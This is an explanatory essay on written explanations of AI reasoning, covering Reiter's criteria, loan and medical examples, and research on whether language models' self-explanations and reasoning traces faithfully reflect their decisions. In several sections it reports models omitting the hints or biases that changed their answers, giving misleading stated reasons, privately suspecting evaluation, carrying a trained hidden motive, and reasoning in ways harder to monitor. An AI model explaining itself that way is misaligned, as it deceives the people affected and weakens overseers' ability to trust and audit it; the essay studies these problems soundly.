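# Why written explanations of AI reasoning must be accurate, useful and easy to understand

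## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, such as a refused loan or a flagged medical scan. Many of its methods produce numbers, charts or highlighted words. Saeed and Omlin noted in *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a review of 58 earlier papers, that the methods of the time seemed to suit readers who already knew something about machine learning. AI systems now often give explanations in ordinary sentences, and many of their readers have no technical training.

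Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, works on natural language generation, which means building programs that turn data into readable text. In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (2019), he argued that explanations in English or any other human language should be "accurate, useful, and easy to comprehend". These are separate demands, and an explanation can meet any two of them and fail the third. The five-page paper contains no experiment. It began as a blog post of 19 July 2019, in which Reiter (2019) named evaluation, "conceptual alignment" and narrative as the main difficulties.

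Reiter's evidence is a human-written passage from a 1993 report for the oil company Statoil, which was deciding whether to drill a well. Reiter chose it at random from many similar ones. The question was whether water or gas lay close to the well. A test had produced only a little water. Pressure readings suggested barriers about 65 and 250 metres away, which left room for a cap of gas above the oil. But the reservoir's pressure was 327.7 bar, and gas would start to bubble out of the oil only if the pressure fell to 273 bar. The oil could therefore have absorbed more gas, which made a gas cap unlikely.

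The passage was meant to help a company make one decision, so a trickle of water too small to affect that decision would not make the passage wrong. Its audience was engineers and geologists, who know what "minor amounts" means in a well test. The writer also joined the facts into a narrative with words such as "however" and "therefore", and was open about uncertainty, calling one thing a "possibility" and another "unlikely". Reiter thinks AI systems will have to do all of this to explain complex reasoning well.

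One passage can illustrate that view but hardly prove it. An explanation of an AI output also has to describe how the system reached that output, and the oil-well passage doesn't show how to do this. It gives reasons for believing something about a rock formation, and nobody reads it to learn how the geologist reached her view. If she had started with a hunch and then written down good reasons for it, she would still have served the company well. But a bank would mislead a customer if its program refused a loan for one reason and the bank gave the customer another.

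Reiter set out four research challenges. The evaluation challenge is to find cheap but reliable ways of measuring whether an explanation works, since readers' opinions of it may not be enough. The vague-language challenge is to use easy phrases such as "minor amount" without readers misinterpreting them. The narrative challenge is to turn a calculation that weighs many inputs at once into a few key messages with causal or argumentative links. The data-quality challenge is to tell readers when biased, missing or incorrect data make the output less reliable.

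Whether an explanation is useful depends on what the reader is trying to do. Reiter mentions engineers who want to debug a system, and professionals who will not act on a recommendation until they trust it, because they will be blamed if it goes wrong. He also mentions scrutability, the extent to which an explanation lets its reader detect mistakes in the AI's reasoning. Trust and scrutability can conflict, because an explanation that exposes a mistake should make its reader trust the answer less.

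Other researchers have proposed similar lists. A year before Reiter, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) asked for explanations that communicate effectively, are sufficiently accurate, are sufficiently truthful and satisfy the user's wish to know. The word "sufficiently" implies that accuracy is a matter of degree, while Reiter's short formula leaves open how much accuracy a reader needs. More recently, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, judged explanations by their faithfulness, plausibility and utility. Faithfulness and utility correspond closely to "accurate" and "useful". Plausibility is only loosely related to "easy to comprehend", because Sun's definition covers whether an explanation seems convincing as well as understandable, and a reader can be convinced by an explanation they have misunderstood. Reiter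 also had a central role in a European doctoral programme on explanations in natural language, which ran from 2019 to 2024 and produced 58 publications, according to Alonso-Moral's *The NL4XAI program*.

### The texts that now serve as explanations

Some written explanations start life as numbers. A feature attribution is a number for each input that shows how far it pushed a model's output up or down. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for computing such numbers. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. SHAP takes an idea from game theory about sharing out a joint payoff. It compares the model's prediction with and without a given input, does this for every combination of the other inputs, and takes a weighted average of the differences. The results add up to the prediction:

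prediction = base value + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

A language model can then turn the numbers into prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* for forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The forecasting model had nine inputs: the household's use in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. Two language models received the forecast, the inputs and the SHAP values, and each wrote an explanation of at most six bullet points and 200 words. A narrative explanation is a text of this kind that links selected facts with words like "because" and "although" instead of listing them. The language model that writes it plays no part in the forecast and works only from the figures the researchers supply.

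A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. In what Sun calls "predict-then-explain", the model answers first and then writes an explanation using both the question and its answer as input. A person who asks a chatbot to justify its last reply gets this kind of explanation. The model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

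A model writes a reasoning trace before it gives its answer, and draws on that text to produce the answer. Even so, *State over Tokens* (2025) warns against reading the trace as a record of how the model got there. A trace can set out a valid path to the solution that would convince any human reader and still omit factors that affected the answer.

Users often do not see the trace itself. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the visible reasoning is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text. On the newest Claude models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer turns it on. Someone who reads the summary to learn how Claude reached an answer is assuming that the summary matches the trace and that the trace matches the computation.

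"Accurate" can mean two things here. Explanation accuracy, which many papers call faithfulness, is whether an explanation correctly describes how the system reached its output. Decision accuracy is whether the output itself is correct. Reiter is asking for explanation accuracy, since he compares explanations by how well they describe the way the model works. A medical program can reach the right diagnosis while its explanation cites a symptom that played no part. It can also reach the wrong diagnosis and accurately explain how it did so, which is useful because a doctor may be able to see from the explanation where the program went wrong.

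For nonexperts, plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it is accurate. A plausible explanation can lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one.

### A refused loan

The three demands are independent, which is easier to see with an example. Suppose a bank's program starts every applicant at 50 points and approves anyone who ends with 40 or more. One applicant loses 22 points for having only eight months of credit history and 14 for a missed payment, and gains 6 for her income.

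50 − 22 − 14 + 6 = 20

The bank refuses the applicant's loan and owes her an explanation. It could send her the calculation as the program stores it: "B50; CH08 −22; DQ1 −14; INC +6; S20 < T40." Every figure is correct, and a loan officer who knew the codes could use them to advise her, but she cannot use the explanation because she cannot read it.

Or the bank could write, "Your income was too low." This is clear but false, since her income raised her score. People expect lenders to care about income, so she has no particular reason to doubt the explanation. She may spend the next year looking for better-paid work when the problem was something else.

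A false explanation can be clear and useful, at least for a while, so accuracy isn't just a precondition of usefulness, even if the income letter fails on both. Suppose the applicant is told, "Your short credit history was the only thing that counted against you." This is false, because the missed payment lowered her score by 14 points. If she believes it, waits until her credit history is long enough not to lower her score, and applies again, she will score 42 and get the loan. But she still won't know that missed payments matter, and with only two points to spare, another one would put her below the cutoff.

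A third letter might read, "Your score was below our limit." This is true and easy to understand, but she could have worked it out from the refusal.

A better letter would read, "We refused the loan mainly because your credit history is only eight months long. With a longer history and nothing else changed, you would have scored 42, and you needed 40." This explanation relies on a counterfactual, a changed version of the input used to test whether the output would change. Removing the 22-point deduction for the short history raises the score from 20 to 42, whereas removing the deduction for the missed payment raises it only to 34, and the bank would still have refused. The bank therefore has good reason to mention the credit history first.

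Even this letter passes only if the applicant wants to know what to do next. If she suspects that the bank has confused her record with someone else's, she needs to know about the missed payment, which the letter leaves out. None of these letters shows whether the refusal was a good decision, because she might have repaid the loan in full.

### Why nonexperts are the hard case

Here, a nonexpert is a reader who doesn't know how the AI system works and often doesn't know enough about the subject to check its answer. A loan officer who saw the letter about income could look up the score and spot the mistake, but the applicant has only the letter.

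People find it harder to check the answer itself in an unfamiliar subject, even when they have an explanation. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a program's attempts to recognise handwritten digits, some in the numerals they had used since childhood and some in Kannada, a script from southern India. The explanation for each attempt was three similar examples from the program's training data. Participants found it harder to tell right classifications from wrong ones when the digits were Kannada. The explanations were pictures rather than sentences, but because the same people judged both scripts, the comparison isolates unusually well the effect of knowing the subject.

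Inaccurate explanations are harder still to catch, because the reader would need to know what the system actually did. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees the reasoning traces that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems. For a given sentence in the trace, participants had to say which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, make the model write something different. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models had solved every problem correctly, but that did not help people follow the process. The test is strict, since in the paper's example the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and a reader could follow the arithmetic without guessing that. Still, people who read a trace as an account of how the model reached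 its answer seem to get much of it wrong.

Readers sometimes notice when an explanation is hard to understand, but nonexperts may not. Reiter describes a professor of ecology who struggled with explanations from a leaf-classifying system because they used features he did not normally use, and who knew he was struggling. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, studied an online tool that estimates a patient's chance of having a baby through fertility treatment. All of the health professionals who left feedback found its results understandable, compared with 78% of the patients. When the researchers then tested 11 people with experience of IVF, those who felt they understood the results better tended to score slightly worse on questions about them and to trust the tool more. Eleven people are far too few to establish a negative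 relationship. But in an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues, people who received explanations also overrated their understanding, especially nonexperts, and their ratings fell after they took a test.

Useless explanations are no easier to detect. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security pensions in a series of made-up cases. After each practice case, one group read explanations with real information about how the choice works, one read "placebic" explanations that contained nothing new, and one read none. The people given informative explanations later made smaller errors on their own than those given placebic ones, but they clearly outperformed the group with no explanations only in the bonus money they earned. Yet participants rated both kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. *Not All Explanations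 are Created Equal* (2025) reports the same pattern for chess puzzles, where people given placebic explanations did quite well while the AI assistant was helping them but badly once they had to choose their moves alone.

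## Does a model's own account of its answer match how it reached it?

A model's explanation of its own answer may not be accurate. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that such an explanation can't accurately describe how the model produced the answer.

Sarkar bases his argument on how language models write. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a likely continuation of everything before it. When a user asks about an earlier answer, the model runs again. To explain how it reached that answer, it would need facts about the first run, such as which training data mattered or what the activations were (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text). If it has no access to those facts during the second run, it cannot report them. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the explanation in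 one message doesn't solve this problem. The request may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation is still only more text. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

Ordinary training does little to make a model's explanation match how it reached its answer. Developers train models to give coherent and helpful replies, and a person rating a reply can judge whether an explanation is coherent without seeing the computation behind the answer. Developers also cannot simply write correct explanations for a model to imitate. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that an accurate explanation depends on what influenced that particular model, and that a detail that changes one model's answer may make no difference to another's.

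Sarkar is right that nothing forces a self-explanation to be accurate, but "cannot" seems too strong. Whether a model has access to facts about its earlier run is an empirical question. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, also computes each new token partly from activations for the earlier text, including the question and its own answer. So some information about the first run is available to the model, though it may not use it.

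His main example doesn't settle the matter either. Two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that it "is a real case" and could be found in legal databases. But they asked whether the case existed, not how ChatGPT had come up with it, so the reply was an ordinary factual error. The episode is a good reason not to use a model's second reply to check its first, but it isn't evidence about whether models explain their answers accurately.

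Sarkar also thinks many users don't need to know how the model works. Someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does. He therefore suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. This would suit the spreadsheet user, who can test the formula, but not a refused loan applicant, who needs to know what actually counted against her.

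### Hidden hints

In early tests of self-explanations, researchers added a hint to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the hint. For example, a multiple-choice question might be followed by a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model answers A without the remark and B with it, the remark changed the answer, and an explanation that covers only the subject matter leaves out the deciding factor. Turpin and colleagues published tests of this kind in 2023, as did Anthropic in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Both found that models often fail to mention the hint that changed their answer.

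These tests look only at cases where the hint changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every detail of every question would pass. They have also become less informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models are less easily swayed by planted hints, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores the hint might still give a wrong account of everything else that influenced its answer. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

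### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues therefore tried a different approach. If an explanation accurately describes how a model decides, reading it should help a person predict what the model will decide in a similar case. Researchers call this property simulatability.

In one test, a model is given a short description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Researchers then find a second patient in the same dataset who differs from the first in one or two respects, such as age or cholesterol. A separate model, the predictor, is given both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts the original model's answer for the second patient. It then predicts again, this time with the explanation as well. The original model then answers the question about the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions against that answer.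 If the model changes its answer because the second patient is older, an accurate explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age.

The researchers score the explanations with a measure they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% of the time with them. Then

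NSG = (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 0.27

With the explanations, the predictor makes about 27% fewer errors. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made its predictions perfect, and a negative score would mean that they made them worse. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the original error rate puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. For example, a predictor whose accuracy rises from 95% to 97% gains only two percentage points but makes 40% fewer errors. However, the score becomes unstable when the original error rate is small.

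The second case needs to be realistic and similar to the first. Earlier researchers often inserted random words or asked a language model to edit the question, which can produce patients who make no medical sense. If the second case is too different, the predictor needs information that no explanation of the first answer would contain. In an earlier example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up question is about a pea and a dollar bill. Predicting the second answer requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records that differed in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about car crashes.

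They tested 18 models with these 7,000 pairs, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped. NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, a gain of about 4 to 11 percentage points in raw accuracy. The results were similar when the predictors read reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Averaged over the models, NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

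A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it, so the researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements.

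Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent and counts against Sarkar's claim that self-explanations have no special standing, but it is small. The outsiders saw only the question and the answer, yet their explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was apparently something any competent model would write about a patient with those symptoms.

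Even the remaining tenth need not come from looking back at the earlier computation. If the model assessed the patient again without using anything from its first run, it would probably weigh age and cholesterol much as it had before, because it is the same model. That alone could make its explanation more accurate than an outsider's.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that carrying straight on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve,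 although its explanation implied that it would carry straight on. One pair of answers could be due to chance, since a model may answer differently on another run, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

The study supports a fairly modest conclusion. The predictors were language models, and people may learn less from the same explanations. In the arithmetic test by Levy and colleagues, people who read reasoning traces did barely better than guessing. The study's tasks all had two possible answers and mostly involved short lists of facts, a much narrower range than what people ask chatbots about. Nobody has yet worked out how to apply the measure to free-form replies. The models that wrote the explanations also had no obvious incentive to hide anything.

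An explanation can help with prediction without describing the cause. Suppose a lending program marks applicants down for having a short credit history, but one applicant is told she was marked down for being young. Young people tend to have short credit histories, so someone who believes this explanation will often predict the program's decisions correctly. But it misleads the applicant, because her age played no part. An explanation can also correctly name the deciding factor in one case but give so little idea of its weight that it doesn't help predict the next.

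### What the explanations leave out

Even when the average score is good, there may also be factors that change only a few decisions in every hundred. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched for such factors in the reasoning that seven models wrote when screening job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students.

The researchers had a language model read 30 applications for each task and suggest features that might affect the decision. For each feature, it wrote two versions of an application, one that made the feature prominent and one that removed it or played it down. If a feature has no effect, chance changes in the decision should go in each direction about equally often. The researchers therefore looked for features that pushed decisions significantly more one way than the other, then checked whether the model making the decisions gave those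 features as reasons. They counted a feature as an "unverbalized bias" if that model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, fair or unfair.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but found in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a reason in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

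The rejected applicant would find nothing suspicious in her explanation, because her debts are real, lenders do care about debt, and hers may well have affected the decision. To discover the omission, she would have to see the other application, and she would need many more such pairs to rule out chance.

All seven models had unmentioned biases on at least one task. Gender biases favoured women, and racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Other biases are less familiar from work on discrimination. QwQ-32B, for example, was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no language. Two Gemma models' loan approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 points higher when the application was in formal English. Training a model to reason at length doesn't appear to remove unmentioned biases, since QwQ-32B had as many in loan decisions as a related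 model without that training.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. It brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention can be inaccurate. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant, which the researchers' method counted as disclosure. If the background did change the decision, the dismissal is a false statement about how Grok decided, and arguably worse than not mentioning the background at all.

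The method seems to work reasonably well. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, they detected 85% of the planted biases, and raised no false alarms when the model openly stated its bias. The individual effects should be read with some caution, because most are between 2 and 6 percentage points and about a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. A changed name can also suggest more than ethnicity, and the method cannot find a factor that nobody thought to test.

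Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that changes in education and occupation made explanations of income predictions more likely to mislead, while changes in race, sex and age did not. The two studies used different tasks, but their findings would be compatible even if the tasks had been the same. If a factor changes only four decisions in a hundred, an explanation that omits it can predict the other ninety-six almost as well as one that includes it. Simulatability is therefore a poor test for rare but serious omissions, which applicants have most reason to fear.

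### Can anyone measure accuracy?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that existing tests suit self-explanations. Most tests change the input and see what happens to the output. This makes sense if a model gives stable answers, but a language model may answer the same question differently on another run. It may also change its answer because someone removed a comma, which tells us nothing about its reasons. Tests that delete the supposedly important words have the opposite problem, because language models can sometimes do the task without them. Some still classify the sentiment of a sentence after every word that expresses sentiment is deleted.

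The instability is a nuisance, but researchers can measure it. Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated the NSG that a predictor would reach if it always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual figures were 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both models. The comma problem also matters less when a test looks for a consistent direction across thousands of pairs, as Arcuschin and colleagues' test did, because the effects of stray changes in wording should mostly cancel out.

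The objection to testing explanations by deleting words is harder to answer. But Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if removing the words an explanation cites doesn't change the answer, that can be evidence against the explanation. They also set simulatability aside in a footnote because, they argue, it derives from faithfulness and plausibility. Their case is therefore weakest against simulatability, the test that currently provides the best evidence for self-explanations.

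A better reason for caution is that different tests of faithfulness can give different results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues scored models' explanations with two published measures of faithfulness, to pick the most faithful ones as examples for the models to learn from. The measures often gave substantially different results, and the choice of measure affected which explanations were picked. Sun also concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim that its explanations are "faithful" unless the company names the test it used.

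Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions and act on them. They still want explanations to be accurate, because in their view "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But if existing tests can't establish which explanations are accurate, nobody knows which ones are safe to act upon.

One proposal is to treat a model's explanations of its own answers as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model might list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. This is sensible because a doctor can check the evidence and doesn't much care where the argument came from. It helps much less if the reader is a nonexpert who can't judge the argument, or someone who has already received a decision and wants to know the reason for it.

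### Training models to give accurate explanations

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate explanations, perhaps special training could. But it is hard to find something to reward, because nobody has a set of explanations known to be accurate.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) constructed explanations to use as training data. They gave a model a sentence such as "I hate waking up early" and had it classify the sentiment. They then blanked out one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. They treated the word that caused the largest drop, presumably "hate" in this case, as the correct explanation. They trained two versions of the model Tulu 2 on 50,000 examples of this kind. To test the result, they asked the model to name the most important word in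 a new sentence, blanked out that word, and counted the explanation as faithful if the classification changed.

On a dataset of sentiment in tweets, the smaller model's score rose from 12% to 30% and the larger model's from 14% to 26%. Training on one type of explanation also helped somewhat with others. For example, a model trained to name the important word got better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own classification. But when the smaller model had to name the key word in news stories, its score fell from 25% to 20%.

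These scores are low partly because the test fails some correct explanations. "I hate this awful film" stays negative if either "hate" or "awful" is removed, so a model that correctly names one of them will fail. Even the explanations that the researchers constructed for training, each based on the most influential word they could find, passed only about a third of the time on the tweets.

Cheah and colleagues rewarded a model for disclosing what changed its answers. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stays late", the model answers that Jordan wants to take the credit. The added word changed the answer, so the explanation should mention it. During training, the model earned a reward if it mentioned an added word that had changed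 its answer, or left out one that had not. The earlier hint tests lacked the second condition, so a model could do well on them by mentioning everything.

The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 0 means the mentions are uninformative, and 1 means they perfectly match which words changed the answer. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, started near zero and reached as much as 0.66. On question sets they had not trained on, the best score was 0.69. The researchers also checked whether the models raised their scores by copying out large parts of the question or by writing less to avoid mistakes, and found no sign of either.

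Another of their experiments bears on Sarkar's argument. Before using rewards, they trained the models to predict whether an inserted word would change their own answers. The models became good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still failed to mention the words. A model can apparently learn to recognise what influences it without explaining its answers any more accurately. If so, some of the inaccuracy comes from how models write explanations, not only from a lack of access to the relevant facts.

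The main weakness is that the training doesn't carry over well from one kind of influence to another. Llama got somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion after training on random words, but not the other way round, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A developer can only reward a model for disclosing influences that the developer has thought of and can vary. Nobody had thought of Spanish as an influence on QwQ-32B's interview decisions until an automated search found it.

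### Reading the activity inside a model

All of these tests rely on a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's activations can also study what happens inside it. But activations are long lists of numbers, and until recently only specialists could learn much from them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to turn a model's activations into sentences. It uses two additional copies of the model. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The first copy earns a larger reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. This training ties the text to the model's activations, unlike the training behind an ordinary self-explanation.

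In the full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues score the reconstruction as follows:

score = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error from always guessing the average activation)

Their systems reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions capture a good deal and still lose between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation.

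A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be false. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a human reader, so in principle the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the describing copy for drifting too far from where it started. The describing copy still tends to invent details. If a text is about a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text never mentions. It gets the theme right but the detail wrong, presumably because the reconstruction depends mostly on the theme.

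There is some evidence that the descriptions pick up real causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half of their attempts, the model changed its rhyme to match. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the replies.

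The technique can also reveal things that a model leaves out of its reasoning trace. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the descriptions indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. No one can check directly whether Claude "suspected" anything, but the figure fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which is some evidence that the descriptions reflect something real.

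The descriptions help, but the practical results are still limited. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and then had an automated investigator look for it. With the descriptions but no access to the data used to instil the motive, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the descriptions. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens of description for each activation it reads.

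The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As a model does more of its work without writing it down, readers can learn less from its reasoning trace, even if the trace is accurate.

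Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic has used its text descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, but warns that the descriptions can be wrong. Its researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm their findings by other methods before fully trusting them, but a nonexpert with a single explanation can't do either.

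## Does turning a model's numbers into a story make the explanation less true?

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer is hard to check because nobody has a reliable record of the process. An explanation written from feature attributions is easier to check because anyone who has the numbers can compare the text with them.

A lender might produce a written explanation of a loan decision in three steps. A prediction model estimates the risk that the applicant won't repay. SHAP or a similar method then gives each input's contribution to that estimate. Finally, a language model or a fill-in template turns the largest contributions into sentences. The applicant usually sees only those sentences.

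An attribution can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose a program approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady job and a long credit history, and it refuses a woman who has neither. If the baseline is an applicant who has both, SHAP gives her −0.5 for the missing job and −0.5 for the missing history, because it splits the drop from 1 (approved) to 0 (refused) equally between them. Getting a steady job alone would not change the decision, but she might reasonably conclude from these scores that it would get her halfway to approval.

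A language model can misdescribe the numbers when it turns them into sentences. It may reverse a sign, so that something in the applicant's favour appears as a reason for the refusal. It may also leave out a factor that mattered or invent a cause. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns et al., 2023) tests XAIstories, a system that uses GPT-4 to write narrative explanations. In one example, an image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the classification. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a missile launch. That is a reasonable guess, but the blurring test shows only that the cloud affected the classification, not why.

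### Reiter's smoker

Reiter saw the last step as a challenge because people understand a narrative better than a list of numbers and probabilities. His example is John, a 67-year-old white man who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years, graduated from high school and has no family history of lung cancer. An online calculator estimated that John had a 6% risk of developing lung cancer within six years.

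Reiter thinks the most accurate explanation simply lists these facts and the result. But he expects people to better understand a version that starts with John's decades of heavy smoking, continues "so he may develop lung cancer", and then uses "even though" to mention that the disease doesn't run in his family. The writer adds "so" and "even though" to connect the facts. Reiter concedes that this isn't the most accurate description of the model, which combines all the facts about John into a probability without classing each one as good or bad.

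This inaccuracy seems fairly harmless. If the calculator would give a higher risk to an otherwise identical man with a family history, then John's lack of one counts in his favour, and "even though" is a fair way to put it. The omissions matter more, because "may develop lung cancer" fits a risk of 60% as well as one of 6%, and a reader who sees only the story can't tell that the calculator used John's age. A writer could put the 6% back without spoiling the story.

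### One credit decision, told two ways

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations should be stories rather than lists. They illustrate the difference with a loan applicant and five SHAP values:

| Input | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
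| Housing | rents | −0.04 |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

Their list begins with the prediction, "Good Credit Risk", and then gives each input with its rank and contribution. According to the story version, the size of the loan, listed at +0.13, pushed the prediction towards bad risk, and the four inputs with minus signs pushed it towards good risk. A lay reader who saw only the list would probably take +0.13 as good news, since the prediction is good and the number is positive. That reader could get all five directions wrong, although every figure in the list is correct. In this case, the story gives a lay reader a more accurate idea of what happened.

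The story also adds a sequence, in which the model starts with the credit amount, then turns to the applicant's age, and then builds "on that shift" by considering her housing. SHAP values have no such order, because the method averages over every combination of inputs. The prediction models in Cedro and Martens's experiments are random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. Each tree tests inputs in some order, but that order varies from tree to tree, and the story's order comes from the size of the SHAP values. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model used the applicant's age only because she had asked for a large loan.

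The example is also inconsistent, because the table's caption gives the prediction as high credit risk while both explanations give it as good credit risk. The caption is probably wrong, since the five contributions add up to −0.09, which points towards good risk if a minus sign means lower risk. But the table leaves out the base value and the remaining inputs, so the sum isn't conclusive.

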